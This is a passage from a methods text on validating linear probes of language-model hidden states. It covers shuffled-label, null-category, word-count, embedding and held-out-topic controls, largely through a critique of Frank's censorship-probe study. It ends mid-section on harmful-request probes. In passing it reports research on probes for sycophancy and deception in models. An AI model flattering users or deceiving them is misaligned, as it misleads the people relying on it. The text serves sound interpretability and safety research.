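Two studies from 2026 show why the choice of unit matters. Jiang trained small models on sequences of symbols. In one task, a model reads a string of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested, and a probe predicts the depth from the hidden state at each position. Depth changes by one step at a time, so position alone carries some information about it. Predicting depth from position alone gives 24.2 percent accuracy, compared with 9.1 percent for a random guess among the 11 possible depths.

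Jiang moved each sequence's entire list of labels to another sequence, which preserves the relation between position and depth. Shuffling positions one by one would have broken that relation, and any accuracy the real probes gained from position alone would have counted in their favor. Over ten shuffles and three training runs, average control accuracy stayed between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, while the real probes reached 100 percent. Ten shuffles cannot bring p below 1/11, or about 0.09, but a gap of 75 points is large enough to make a p-value unnecessary.

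The second study applies the same method to EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain, rather than to language models. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained linear probes on the outputs of pretrained networks, including REVE and BIOT, to detect seizures and dementia. The recordings are cut into thousands of four-second segments. Every segment from a participant in the dementia task has that person's diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people and gave all of a person's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. Each epilepsy patient has segments with and without a seizure, so she shuffled those labels within each patient. She refitted the probes on 100 shuffles per task, using the same folds each time. The counts of shuffles follow from her p-values.

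| Task and network | Real AUROC | Shuffled AUROC (mean ± standard deviation) | Shuffles at least as good | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or none, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 9 | 0.0990 |

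All four baselines average about 0.5, but their spreads differ by up to a factor of ten. The seizure task has 9,712 separately labeled segments. The comparison of the two dementias has only 59 participants, so few independent labels that an AUROC of 0.67 is not very unusual by chance. If Zare had shuffled the labels of BIOT's 11,267 dementia segments one by one, the spread would probably have been close to 0.01, and 0.687 would have seemed like overwhelming evidence.

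The same problem arises with Frank's prompts. If the claim is about political topics in general, his six topics are the independent examples, and a shuffle should swap the labels in all of a topic's pairs together. That leaves only 2^6 = 64 labellings. Exchanging the two classes in any labelling gives the same accuracy, so p cannot fall below 2/64, or about 0.03. Adding topics would lower that limit, but writing more prompts on the same six would not.

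A low p-value shows that the labels and the hidden states are related, but not what connects them. Zare also trained probes to identify which of two datasets a recording came from, one with 88 participants and the other with 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. On held-out data, the AUROC was 1.000 for all five networks, while the shuffled labels averaged between 0.488 and 0.506. But the datasets differ in equipment, processing, population and diagnoses, and the probe could be using any of these. Someone who took all their dementia patients from one dataset and all their healthy participants from the other could get the same perfect score and wrongly conclude that the probe detects dementia. Shuffling would not expose the mistake, because it breaks the labels' link to the equipment as well as any link to the disease.

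## Choosing null categories and surface baselines

To find out what connects the labels to the hidden states, a researcher needs comparisons that keep some possible connections and remove others. For a null category pair, the researcher uses the same probe but replaces the concept with two topics unrelated to the claim. A surface baseline predicts the original labels from simple features of the text instead of the hidden states.

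### Frank's null categories

Frank trained probes on three pairs of everyday topics, with 8 prompts per topic, and scored them by training accuracy, as he had the political probe. These are his results for Qwen3-8B:

| Pair | Prompts | Training accuracy | Layers at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive or control | 24 + 24 | 100% | all 12 probed |
| Science or history | 8 + 8 | 100% | all 12 probed |
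| Food or technology | 8 + 8 | 100% | all 12 probed |
| Geography or music | 8 + 8 | 100% | all 12 probed |

In Microsoft's Phi-4, all the pairs reached 100 percent at each of the 16 layers he probed.

A perfect score does not show that the model encodes political content in a special way. If the first row were evidence of a dedicated political detector, the same reasoning would also support a dedicated food detector.

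Food and technology differ in meaning, unlike groups made by shuffling labels, and any competent language model's hidden states will reflect that difference. A perfect score on this pair therefore reflects both a real difference and easy separability, so it does not show that the probe found nothing. Frank's results hint at the real difference, because his null pairs reached 100 percent at every probed layer and his shuffled labels did so only from layer 3 onward. This is only a hint, since the null pairs also had fewer prompts and were easier to separate.

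Held-out scores on the null pairs would be more useful, but Frank reports held-out scores only for the political prompts. A food-and-technology probe would probably also classify new food and technology prompts well, in which case a high held-out score on political prompts would not distinguish them from the null pairs.

A fairer null category would also copy the make-up of the political set. It could consist of six unrelated topics, such as bridges, chess and bread, with the same numbers of prompts and matched controls. If a probe did equally well on these topics in ordinary cross-validation, its success on the political prompts would not require the six political topics to share anything.

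### Building a closer comparison

A probe can use any property that differs on average between its two sets of prompts. If the sensitive prompts are accusatory and the controls are neutral, the probe may simply detect accusations. Length, question format, language, country and degree of controversy can cause the same problem.

Frank's second set of prompts deals with several of these. It has 32 prompts on eight topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, written at four levels of intensity from neutral to provocative. Each has a Western parallel with the same structure. Questions about Tiananmen are paired with ones about Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard soldiers shot four students dead during a 1970 protest. Xinjiang is paired with the internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Because both sides have the same mix of intensities, tone alone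 should not predict the label.

Frank also checked that models treat the two prompts in each pair differently. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the sensitive prompt but not its parallel. He left the other three pairs out of his analyses of discrimination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, his Western control for this check, answered all 64 prompts neutrally.

The paper reports no probe scores on these pairs. Frank used them to study how models answer and how their answers change when he removes a direction from the hidden states. So we don't know how well his probes would distinguish a new Tiananmen question from a new Kent State question.

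One of his measurements suggests that the choice of prompts matters a lot. At layer 6 of GLM-4, he compared the political direction with a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.93 with the first set of political prompts and 0.16 with the second.

The Kent State pairs still leave country unmatched. This is hard to fix with a single comparison, since most of what the Chinese government censors concerns China. Several comparison sets can each remove a different explanation. For the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?", they might include these invented examples:

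| Comparison question | Matches | Still differs in |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at Kent State University in May 1970? | format, tone, students killed at a protest | country, scale, censorship in China |
| What happened in Gwangju in May 1980? | format, tone, troops killing protesters, East Asia | country, censorship in China |
| What happened in Tangshan in July 1976? | format, tone, country, many deaths | cause (an earthquake), controversy, censorship in China |

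A probe that only detects China would misclassify the Tangshan question, and one that only detects state violence would misclassify the other two. A probe that gets all three right must be using something else, though that could still be the event's fame.

Length and format are easier to match. *Excess Separability* recommends sorting both sets into ten bands by token count and discarding prompts until each band has equal numbers from both. The prompts should also end in the same token, so that the probe cannot use differences in that token. Frank's 16 Chinese-language prompts are all sensitive, so a probe trained to separate them from English controls could get a perfect score by detecting Chinese.

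### Word-count classifiers

Matching by hand removes only the differences the researcher has thought of. A surface baseline can reveal others. The researcher trains a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and the same train/test split of the prompts, and compares its held-out score with the probe's.

The simplest baseline ignores the text and always predicts the more common label. If a model refuses 80 percent of a set of questions, always predicting "refusal" is 80 percent accurate. The next simplest baseline predicts the label from the length of the prompt alone.

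A word-count classifier turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in the prompt by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In its basic form, this factor is log(N/n), where N is the number of prompts and n is the number that contain the word. With 48 prompts, a word found in all of them gets a factor of 0, and one found in three gets log 16, or about 2.8. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word.

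*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four inputs for its surface baseline: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. It compares the probe with the best of these, the character sequences. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features such as the number of capitalized words, digits and commas, and the subject area of the question. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats both the text classifier and the majority label.

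Keeping the text classifier simple makes its results easier to interpret. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, uses linear word-count models because each word has a single weight. A researcher can list the most influential words, delete them and see how far accuracy falls. If a model this simple already gets nearly everything right, a high score on the same data is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

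A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a prompt than the prompt itself does. A sufficiently powerful text classifier could therefore match any probe, since it could run a copy of the same language model. A surface baseline is useful because it is deliberately limited. If the probe beats a baseline built on word counts, the model has made something easy to read that word counts do not provide.

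The gap between probes and surface baselines varies a lot. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Google's Gemma-3-12B, word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. The paper goes too far in concluding that the probes, particularly Llama's, capture at least some structure that the text alone does not reveal. The word-count classifier used only the responses, while hidden states normally also reflect the preceding question. Whether an answer is sycophantic often depends on what the user said, so a fairer baseline would include both the question and the response.

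Hidden states have a clearer advantage on sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for word counts and word pairs, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations. It attributes the gap to sarcasm and to phrases such as "not bad", where the meaning of the whole differs from the meanings of the separate words. In the same paper, the word-count AUROC for toxic language was 0.904 with about 5,082 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500. Giving the text classifier fewer labels than the probe therefore exaggerates what the hidden states add.

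The gap between a probe and a surface baseline can also depend on the test set. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations and tests it on separate evaluation datasets, where it does much worse than the paper's best probe. Changing datasets may hurt the word-count classifier more because it depends on the vocabulary of its training text.

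Frank reports no text-only baseline. In his ordinary cross-validation, a word-count classifier could do well just by learning that "Tiananmen" occurs in sensitive prompts. If it did, the probe's score would be weak evidence that the probe detects anything more than vocabulary, though this wouldn't prove that the probe relies on the same word.

### The embedding layer and scrambled weights

A word-count baseline treats "glorious" and "wonderful" as unrelated, but a language model's embedding layer gives similar words similar vectors. This layer turns each token into a vector before any further processing, so a probe on these vectors tests how much of the score comes from the meanings of individual words.

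The researcher should average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, because at this layer the last token's vector contains no information about the tokens before it.

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to distinguish positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. The 48 test prompts used no adjectives from the 144 training prompts. Accuracy was still 100 percent at the embedding layer, and at or near 100 percent in all 26 layers above it. The new adjectives had vectors close to those of the training adjectives, so the probes could classify them without the later layers.

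Leung then changed the label to the sentiment of the whole phrase, so that "not wonderful" counted as negative and "not terrible" as positive. A linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot learn this rule, because the positive adjective has to score higher than the negative one on its own but lower after "not". Adding "not" to both phrases changes their averages in the same way, so it cannot reverse the order of their scores.

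On 64 test prompts, accuracy was 50 percent at the embedding layer and rose unevenly to 100 percent by layer 8. The final score matched that for plain sentiment, but this time the layers above the embedding must have combined the words. As Leung points out, the curve shows where the probe becomes able to read the result but does not identify the components that compute it.

Even this rise does not prove that training taught the model about negation, because random nonlinear layers can also combine words in ways that help a linear probe. To test this, a researcher can keep the model's architecture but replace its trained weights with random numbers, or shuffle the entries within each weight matrix. The researcher then runs the same prompts through the altered model and fits a new probe to the resulting states, ideally repeating the test with several random draws.

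Probes can do well even on untrained networks, so Belinkov advises comparing a trained model's score with an untrained model's. Scrambling all the weights except the embeddings separates what the trained word vectors contribute from what the later layers contribute. If the trained model does clearly better than the untrained one, training made the difference, but the comparison does not show whether it was pretraining or alignment training.

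### The cost of subtracting a baseline

In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun shows that subtracting the surface baseline from the probe's score does not always isolate the model's contribution. Braun's test for benchmark contamination trains probes to distinguish the benchmark's items from comparable items that the model has not seen.

Nobody can tell from an item's text whether a model has seen it, so Braun requires two sets that are indistinguishable by text alone. But the words of a prompt largely determine whether it is politically sensitive, so a text classifier that beats chance may be detecting part of the concept itself.

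Braun requires both a random-label task and the strongest available classifier based on surface differences. This text-only classifier combines averaged embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities an independent language model assigns to the text. On WikiMIA, a dataset that compares older Wikipedia text with newer text, it was about 86 percent accurate without using the model under test. Braun therefore gives no verdict on that dataset, however well the probe does. On two parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, the classifier scored between 49 and 52 percent, so the sets were well matched.

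Subtracting the text-only score proved unreliable. When Braun increased the number of text features from 96 to 1,200 in simulations with no contamination, the text classifier's accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent because it had more weights to estimate from the same data. The probe's apparent advantage therefore grew, and the false alarm rate rose from 3 to 99 percent. A large word-count classifier trained on a few dozen prompts could make a probe look good for the same reason, so small baselines such as length are worth including.

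Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The text-only score is the same for every layer, so it cancels out. But a probe can read surface differences more easily from some layers than from others. To measure this, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups by a surface feature and trains a probe to distinguish them. The groups are in effect a null category pair, chosen so that the probe's accuracy at the embedding layer is close to its accuracy on the real comparison. On WikiMIA, accuracy on such splits varied by up to 29 percentage points across layers. Braun subtracts this layer-to-layer pattern from the pattern for the real comparison.

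The correction is an estimate that depends on a random split. Braun tested it on a model whose developers had deliberately included a random half of PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, in its training data. Across eight random seeds for the split, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label scores. If the two sources of error are independent, the total uncertainty is √(1 + 1.30²) to √(1 + 1.56²), or roughly 1.6 to 1.9, times the uncertainty from the shuffles alone.

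The study's one apparently significant result had p = 0.0075. Including the extra variance raised it to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the conclusion. The result was also doubtful because it came from items the model had seen 7 times, while items it had seen 50 times gave nothing significant. The new p-value is only approximate because it assumes independent, normally distributed errors and is based on only eight seeds.

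The same caution applies when comparing a probe with a baseline on a small set. Suppose a probe classifies 47 of 48 held-out prompts correctly and a word-count classifier gets 43 right, a gap of 8 percentage points. If only the probe is right on five prompts and only the word-count classifier is right on one, the two differ on just six prompts. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time, so the gap could easily be luck.

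The table below lists what each control rules out if the probe clearly outperforms the baseline, or still succeeds on the matched set, when scored on held-out prompts.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the probe could do as well with meaningless labels | any real difference between the sets, including length or topic |
| Null category pair of the same size and make-up | any two collections of topics would score as high | a difference in wording or tone peculiar to the real sets |
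| Matched comparison set | the properties it matches, such as length, tone or country | any property it leaves unmatched |
| Majority label | one class is more common | everything in the text |
| Word-count classifier | particular words or short phrases give the label away | similarity between words, word order, context |
| Averaged embeddings | the meanings of single words are enough | combinations of words, including ones that random layers could produce |
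| Scrambled weights | the architecture and the text are enough without training | anything learned in training, whether or not it is the claimed concept |

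## Holding out a whole category: the procedure and the political results

A probe can beat every baseline in that table and still work only on the topics it was trained on, because random cross-validation folds put most topics in both the training and test sets. If 16 of the 48 political and control prompts belong to the Tiananmen category, a probe tested on one of them has usually been trained on about 13 of the others.

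A held-out category test removes that help. The researcher fits the probe on prompts from all topics but one, tests it on the omitted topic, and repeats this until every topic has been left out once. Frank calls the method leave-one-category-out cross-validation.

Adding topics to the earlier simplified model of hidden states makes the difference concrete. Each state still has a part peculiar to the prompt, with a squared length of 100. It may also have a shared part, with a squared length c of 1, whose sign distinguishes political prompts from controls. The new ingredient is a topic part with a squared length t of 20. It distinguishes the political prompts on one topic from their own controls, and is at right angles to the topic parts of all other topics. A ridge probe with λ = 1 trains on n = 40 prompts, made up of five topics with m = 8 prompts each. Its scores for a new political prompt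 are

familiar topic: (nc + mt) / (nc + mt + 101)

new topic: nc / (nc + mt + 101)

| | New prompt, familiar topic | New prompt, new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept present | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Shared concept absent | 0.61 | 0 |

The probe is right every time on topics it was trained on, whether or not they have anything in common, but it does better than chance on a new topic only if the topics do have something in common.

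### The procedure

1. Before fitting any probe, write down the categories and assign every prompt to one of them.
2. Put each control in the same category as the prompt it matches.
3. Fix the layer, the penalty and any rescaling of the data in advance, or choose them using only the training categories.
4. Fit the probe on all categories but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for every category.
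5. For each fold, report the number of prompts and the number of errors of each kind (political prompts labelled "control", and the reverse).
6. Run the same folds with shuffled labels, and with a positive control, which is a property that the probe ought to be able to detect.

The researcher should write down the categories before seeing the probe's errors, because some prompts fit more than one category and deciding where they go afterward can push the score up or down. For example, a question about Hong Kong's annual vigil for the Tiananmen victims fits both the Hong Kong and Tiananmen categories. If it stays in the Hong Kong category, the probe trains on Tiananmen vocabulary before it is tested on the Tiananmen fold, so the researcher should drop the prompt or merge the two topics.

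Controls have to be held out together with the prompts they match. If the researcher held out only the political Tiananmen prompts, the test set would contain a single class, and a probe that labelled everything unfamiliar "political" would score 100 percent. Holding out whole pairs also keeps the probe from training on a prompt that closely matches a test prompt but has the opposite label.

Layer selection is the easiest step to get wrong. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 95.8 percent at each of 12 layers, or two expected errors in 48 prompts. Each layer then has a 13 percent chance of a perfect score. If errors at different layers were independent, at least one of the 12 would be perfect 81 percent of the time, and a researcher who reported the best layer would usually report 100 percent. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, though how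 much smaller is hard to say.

Choosing the layer using only the training folds avoids the problem. With six topics, the researcher sets Tiananmen aside and runs a held-out category test among the other five at every layer. The researcher then fits a probe on all five topics at the layer that did best and tests it on Tiananmen. The researcher repeats these steps for each of the other topics, and the chosen layer may differ between topics. For 12 layers, this takes 360 small ridge fits to choose the layers and six more for the final probes, which is very little computing.

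### Frank's scores

Frank ran the test on eight of his nine models, at about 12 layers in each. For each model, he reports the layer with the highest average accuracy over the six folds. To check that choice, he also gives some averages over a band of layers fixed in advance, from 40 to 75 percent of the model's depth. All accuracies below are percentages.

| Model | Mean of six folds at best layer | Best layer | Weakest fold | Mean over preset band |
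|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 8 | none | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 24 | none | at least 94 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100 | 12 | none | at least 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 26 | Tiananmen, 94 | at least 93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0 | 30 | Tiananmen, 94 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9 | 27 | Xinjiang, 88 | 96.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8 | 12 | Tiananmen, 81 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8 | 22 | Xinjiang, 75 | at least 88 |

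The "at least" figures follow from his statement that the two averages are within 6 points of each other in six of the eight models, so the choice of layer makes little difference for those six. It matters a lot for GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, where someone who had picked a middle layer in advance would probably have reported near 80 percent.

Frank attributes the two large gaps to best layers that lie "very late" in the model, beyond the band. This is true of Phi-4-mini, whose best layer is 30 of 32, but not of GLM-4, whose best layer is 12 of 40 and whose band begins at layer 16. By his layer counts, the best layer is outside the band in six of the eight models, and four of those six have no large gap. (For Qwen3.5-9B he lists 16 layers and a best layer of 24, so one of these numbers must be wrong.) A simpler reading is that GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini have high held-out accuracy at a few layers and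 much lower accuracy elsewhere.

The held-out scores are also surprisingly high compared with those from Frank's random folds, which should be easier because the probe trains on every topic. On the random folds, GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini scored only about 20 points above the shuffled labels, or a little above 70 percent. One possible reason is that random folds can split matched pairs, whereas holding out whole categories keeps them together. The two sets of scores may also come from different layers. Either way, the random folds are a poor guide to how much accuracy a probe loses on a new topic.

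### Recounting the errors

The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of prompts behind them, and the paper's prompt counts are inconsistent. Frank lists four political prompts and four controls for Tiananmen, two of each for Tibet, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, and one of each for Hong Kong and COVID. That makes 24 prompts, but everywhere else in the paper the set has 48.

Some of the fold scores are also impossible with these sizes. Four Xinjiang prompts can give 75 or 100 percent but not 88, and eight Tiananmen prompts can give 87.5 or 100 but not 94. No model could average 99.0 either, because a single error, even in the largest fold, would lower the mean to 97.9.

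Doubling every category solves all of these problems:

| Topic | Prompts as printed | Prompts if doubled | Points one error takes off the fold | Points one error takes off the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 8 | 16 | 6.25 | 1.04 |
| Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping (each) | 4 | 8 | 12.5 | 2.08 |
| Hong Kong, COVID (each) | 2 | 4 | 25 | 4.17 |
| All six | 24 | 48 | | |

The last two columns assume the doubled sizes. With them, we can work back from the published scores to the number of errors:

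- **Qwen3-8B** made one error, on Xinjiang. The fold score is 7/8, or 87.5 percent, and the mean is 100 − 2.08 = 97.9.
- **Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini** made one error each, on Tiananmen. The fold score is 15/16, or 93.75 percent, and the mean is 100 − 1.04 = 99.0.
- **GLM-4** made four. A Tiananmen score of 81 percent is 13/16, so three errors were there. They take 3.12 points off the mean, and the missing 2.08 points must be one error on Tibet, Xinjiang or Xi Jinping.
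- **DeepSeek-R1-7B** made three or four. Two were on Xinjiang (6/8 is 75 percent) and took off 4.17 points. The other 2.08 points could be one error on Tibet or Xi Jinping, or two on Tiananmen. Three errors is the simpler reading.

This is a reconstruction from rounded scores, and counting the prompts in Frank's released data would settle it. Frank also writes that "4 of 8 Tiananmen prompts" appeared in two sets at once, which fits eight political Tiananmen prompts, or 16 with their controls. A later check fits the printed sizes better, because he splits the Tiananmen prompts into two groups of two, though he may have used only some of them. The scores directly support the doubled sizes for Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet (where Qwen3-8B scored 62.5 percent at some layers, or five out of eight). For the other three topics, the doubled sizes assume that the printed proportions are right.

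If the doubled sizes are correct, each probe was trained on 32 to 44 prompts and tested on 4 to 16, rather than the 40 to 46 and 2 to 8 that the paper reports.

The average also depends on which topic an error falls in. In the recount, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each got one prompt wrong, but one scores 97.9 percent and the other 99.0. An error on COVID would have lowered the average four times as much as one on Tiananmen. Averaging over folds is reasonable if each topic should count equally, but a reader needs the error counts as well. The table runs from 93.8 to 100 percent, the paper's conclusion gives 87.5 to 100, and Frank gives 91 to 100 in the follow-up, possibly because each summarizes the results differently. With four errors, GLM-4 would score 91.7 percent if all 48 prompts counted equally, which may be where the 91 comes from.

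The weak folds provide little evidence about individual topics. Frank suggests that some topics, such as Xinjiang and Tibet in Qwen3-8B, are harder because their wording is less distinctive. At that model's best layer, Xinjiang is one prompt short of a perfect score. Across the eight models, the weakest-fold scores account for five errors in 128 answers on Tiananmen (3.9 percent) and three in 64 on Xinjiang (4.7 percent), so the error rates are nearly the same.

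### Are the perfect scores informative because some models fall short?

Frank argues that small samples alone don't explain the 100 percent scores, because if they did, every model would have them, and DeepSeek-R1-7B and GLM-4 do not.

The error counts don't support this. If eight equally good probes each had a 97.5 percent chance of getting any prompt right, on average 2.4 of them would have a perfect score on 48 prompts, 2.9 would make one error and 2.7 would make two or more. Frank's table has three, three and two. An easy test on which probes occasionally err would produce similar results, so the imperfect scores don't show that the test is demanding.

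His conclusion is still partly right, but for a different reason. Memorizing labels doesn't help a probe on a category it has never seen, so a perfect score there must come from something the training topics and the new topic share. This could be political sensitivity or a simpler property shared by all six topics, such as a connection with China. We can't determine which from either the perfect or the imperfect scores.

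Frank also reports bootstrap intervals, which he gets by resampling the results and recomputing the average many times. For the three models with perfect scores, the intervals have zero width because any resample of all-correct results is also perfect, so the zero width is not evidence of certainty. It is more useful to calculate how high the true error rate could be. If the 48 prompts were independent, an error rate of 6 percent would still produce a perfect score about one time in twenty.

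The sample size for a claim about new topics is six. If the probe had a 39 percent chance of making at least one error on each new topic, it would still score perfectly on all six about one time in twenty. So the perfect scores are good evidence that the probe does much better than chance on topics like these, but weak evidence that it would rarely make any errors on another topic.

### Does reasoning training sharpen the concept?

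The second inference comes from comparing two Zhipu models, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1. GLM-Z1 had extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, to improve its reasoning. It scores 100 percent, while GLM-4 scores 94.8 percent. Since the two models have the same architecture, Frank concludes that reasoning training "sharpens encoding".

By the recount, the comparison is zero errors against four. Zhu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two probes on the same items. It ignores every prompt on which both probes are right or both are wrong, and asks whether the disagreements favour one of them. If a is the number of prompts that only the first probe gets right and b the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

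χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

With a = 4 and b = 0, the test statistic is 4, which gives an apparently significant p = 0.046, but the conversion to a p-value is an approximation that is unreliable with so few disagreements. The exact calculation treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Four tosses all come out the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if every disagreement favoured GLM-Z1, p would fall below 0.05 only with six or more.

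A test this small would probably also miss a real difference. Zhu and colleagues want a test to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists (a power of 0.8). If, on average, GLM-4 failed and GLM-Z1 succeeded on one prompt in twelve, and the reverse never happened, 48 prompts would produce the six disagreements needed only 21 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would take about 94 prompts, or more if prompts on the same topic tend to fail together. GLM-4's errors do cluster, with three of the four on Tiananmen.

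The scores in the preset band support Frank's claim better than the ones he cites. In that band, GLM-4 averages 78.8 percent and GLM-Z1 at least 94, a gap of 15 points or more that doesn't depend on picking the best layer. So the two models probably differ in their middle layers, but the cause is unclear, because this is only one pair of models and their later training may have differed in several ways. DeepSeek-R1-7B has the lowest best-layer score in the table, though this small model learned from a much larger model's worked solutions and not from reinforcement learning.

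Frank's own data suggest another explanation. He had Google's Gemini rate how closely each model's answers to Chinese-language political questions follow the Chinese government's account, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5. GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, the two models whose accuracy drops in the preset band, averaged 1.08 and 1.83, while the other six models in the table averaged 3.54 or higher. GLM-Z1, at 3.75, differs from GLM-4 in slant as well as in reasoning training, so whatever made its answers slanted could also have made political content easier to read in its middle layers.

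That would fit Frank's suspicion that training a model to censor sharpens its political direction. The pattern should be tested on more models. If slant and band accuracy were unrelated, the two lowest models would coincide one time in 28, but that figure overstates the evidence because nobody predicted the match beforehand.

### When a failed test means too little data

A low held-out score has at least two possible explanations. The training topics and the new one may share nothing that a linear probe could use, or they may share something that the probe had too few examples to find. To help tell these apart, the researcher can run a positive control, which trains the same kind of probe on the same amount of data to detect a property that the hidden states almost certainly contain. If that probe also fails, the original low score is very weak evidence that the topics share nothing a linear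 probe could use.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) described small maps in text to Google's Gemma-4-31B and had the model choose between two routes, A and B. Sion then used a probe to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, how the route not chosen would have continued. With two possible continuations, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. As a positive control, Sion used the probe to identify the first stop on the chosen route from 12 candidates, where guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Sion set a pass mark of 80 percent for the control before running the experiment.

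The first attempt gave 47.9 percent for the unchosen route, but the control reached only 39.9 percent, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive. Without the control, the result might have looked like evidence that the model keeps no information about the alternative.

Two things had gone wrong. Sion had used layer 56 because probes for the unchosen route did best there, but all of those probes were close to chance, so the choice of layer was nearly arbitrary. Moving to layer 40 raised the control to 75.2 percent. The probe also had too few examples, as its accuracy on the control shows:

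| Training data | Accuracy on the positive control |
|---|---|
| about 218 maps | 39.4% |
| about 421 maps | 62.1% |
| about 852 maps | 75.2% |
| 700 families of related maps | 88.6% |

The first three rows seem to come from layer 40, so they show the effect of more data at a fixed layer. For the last row, Sion used 700 families for training, another 100 to choose the layer and another 200 for the final test. Each family contains variants of one map, and Sion kept each family within one set, for the same reason that matched prompts should stay together. Sion chose the layer using only the control, which avoided favouring a layer that happened to do well on the unchosen route.

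This time the control passed, and the probe scored 52.1 percent on the unchosen route (p = 0.18). This null result is much more informative than the first, because the same kind of probe could read related information from the same states. On a closer control, the continuation of the route the model chose, it scored 75.6 percent. Sion still treats the finding as exploratory and doesn't claim that the information is absent. The probe scored about 2 points above chance on the unchosen route, and Sion estimates that a new test with 600 families would have had only a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

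More data doesn't help if the probe is unsuitable. In an earlier experiment, Sion represented each candidate by the embeddings of its label, without context. That probe scored 2 percent on a harder version of the task, where independent guesses would average about 3 percent. Sion later found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. A positive control run before the main test would have exposed the fault.

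In Frank's study, the probe on Qwen3-8B classifies five of the eight prompts in the Tibet fold correctly at layers 6 to 9, and seven of eight by layer 12. The political concept may not have formed in the earlier layers, or 40 training prompts may be too few to find it there. A suitable control would use the same folds and the same number of prompts to test for a property that varies within every topic, such as whether the prompt is a question or an instruction. That property should be about as hard to detect as the political concept, because a probe that finds an obvious property may still miss a subtle one.

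As a second check, suggested by Sion's table, the researcher can refit the probe on smaller portions of the data to see whether accuracy is still rising when all the data is used. For a held-out category test, the researcher should add topics one at a time, as well as adding prompts. In the simplified model from the start of this section, 40 training prompts on five topics give a score of 0.13 on a new topic. Spreading 40 prompts over 20 topics gives 0.22, because the probe then puts less weight on features of any single topic.

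For his follow-up, Frank assembled 120 pairs of prompts in 15 political categories. This larger set has already overturned one of his small-sample findings. With 16 pairs, he had identified a component in layer 13 of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the likely trigger for refusals, but with 120 pairs he found a likelier one in layer 27. A held-out test on all 15 categories would also give stronger evidence about how a probe handles new topics. If the probe made no errors in any category, the highest plausible chance of an error on the next topic would fall from 39 to 18 percent, by the same one-in-twenty standard as before.

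## Why probes with near-perfect scores fail on new datasets

All of Frank's categories come from one set of prompts, so even a held-out topic shares its style and type of matched control with the training topics. Prompts that someone else collected for another purpose make a harder test. Researchers have tested probes for harmful requests and for deception this way, and many that scored close to 100 percent on held-out prompts from their own dataset did little better than guessing on a new one, while some did worse.

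### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They took the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and fitted a support vector machine, another classifier that can draw a flat boundary. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They used at most 500 prompts from each collection and kept back 20 percent for testing.

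Wang and colleagues fitted their probes on at most 800 prompts, too few for training accuracy to mean anything, and report held-out accuracy instead. They then tested the same probes on three datasets not used for fitting. The ranges below are percentages across all seven models.

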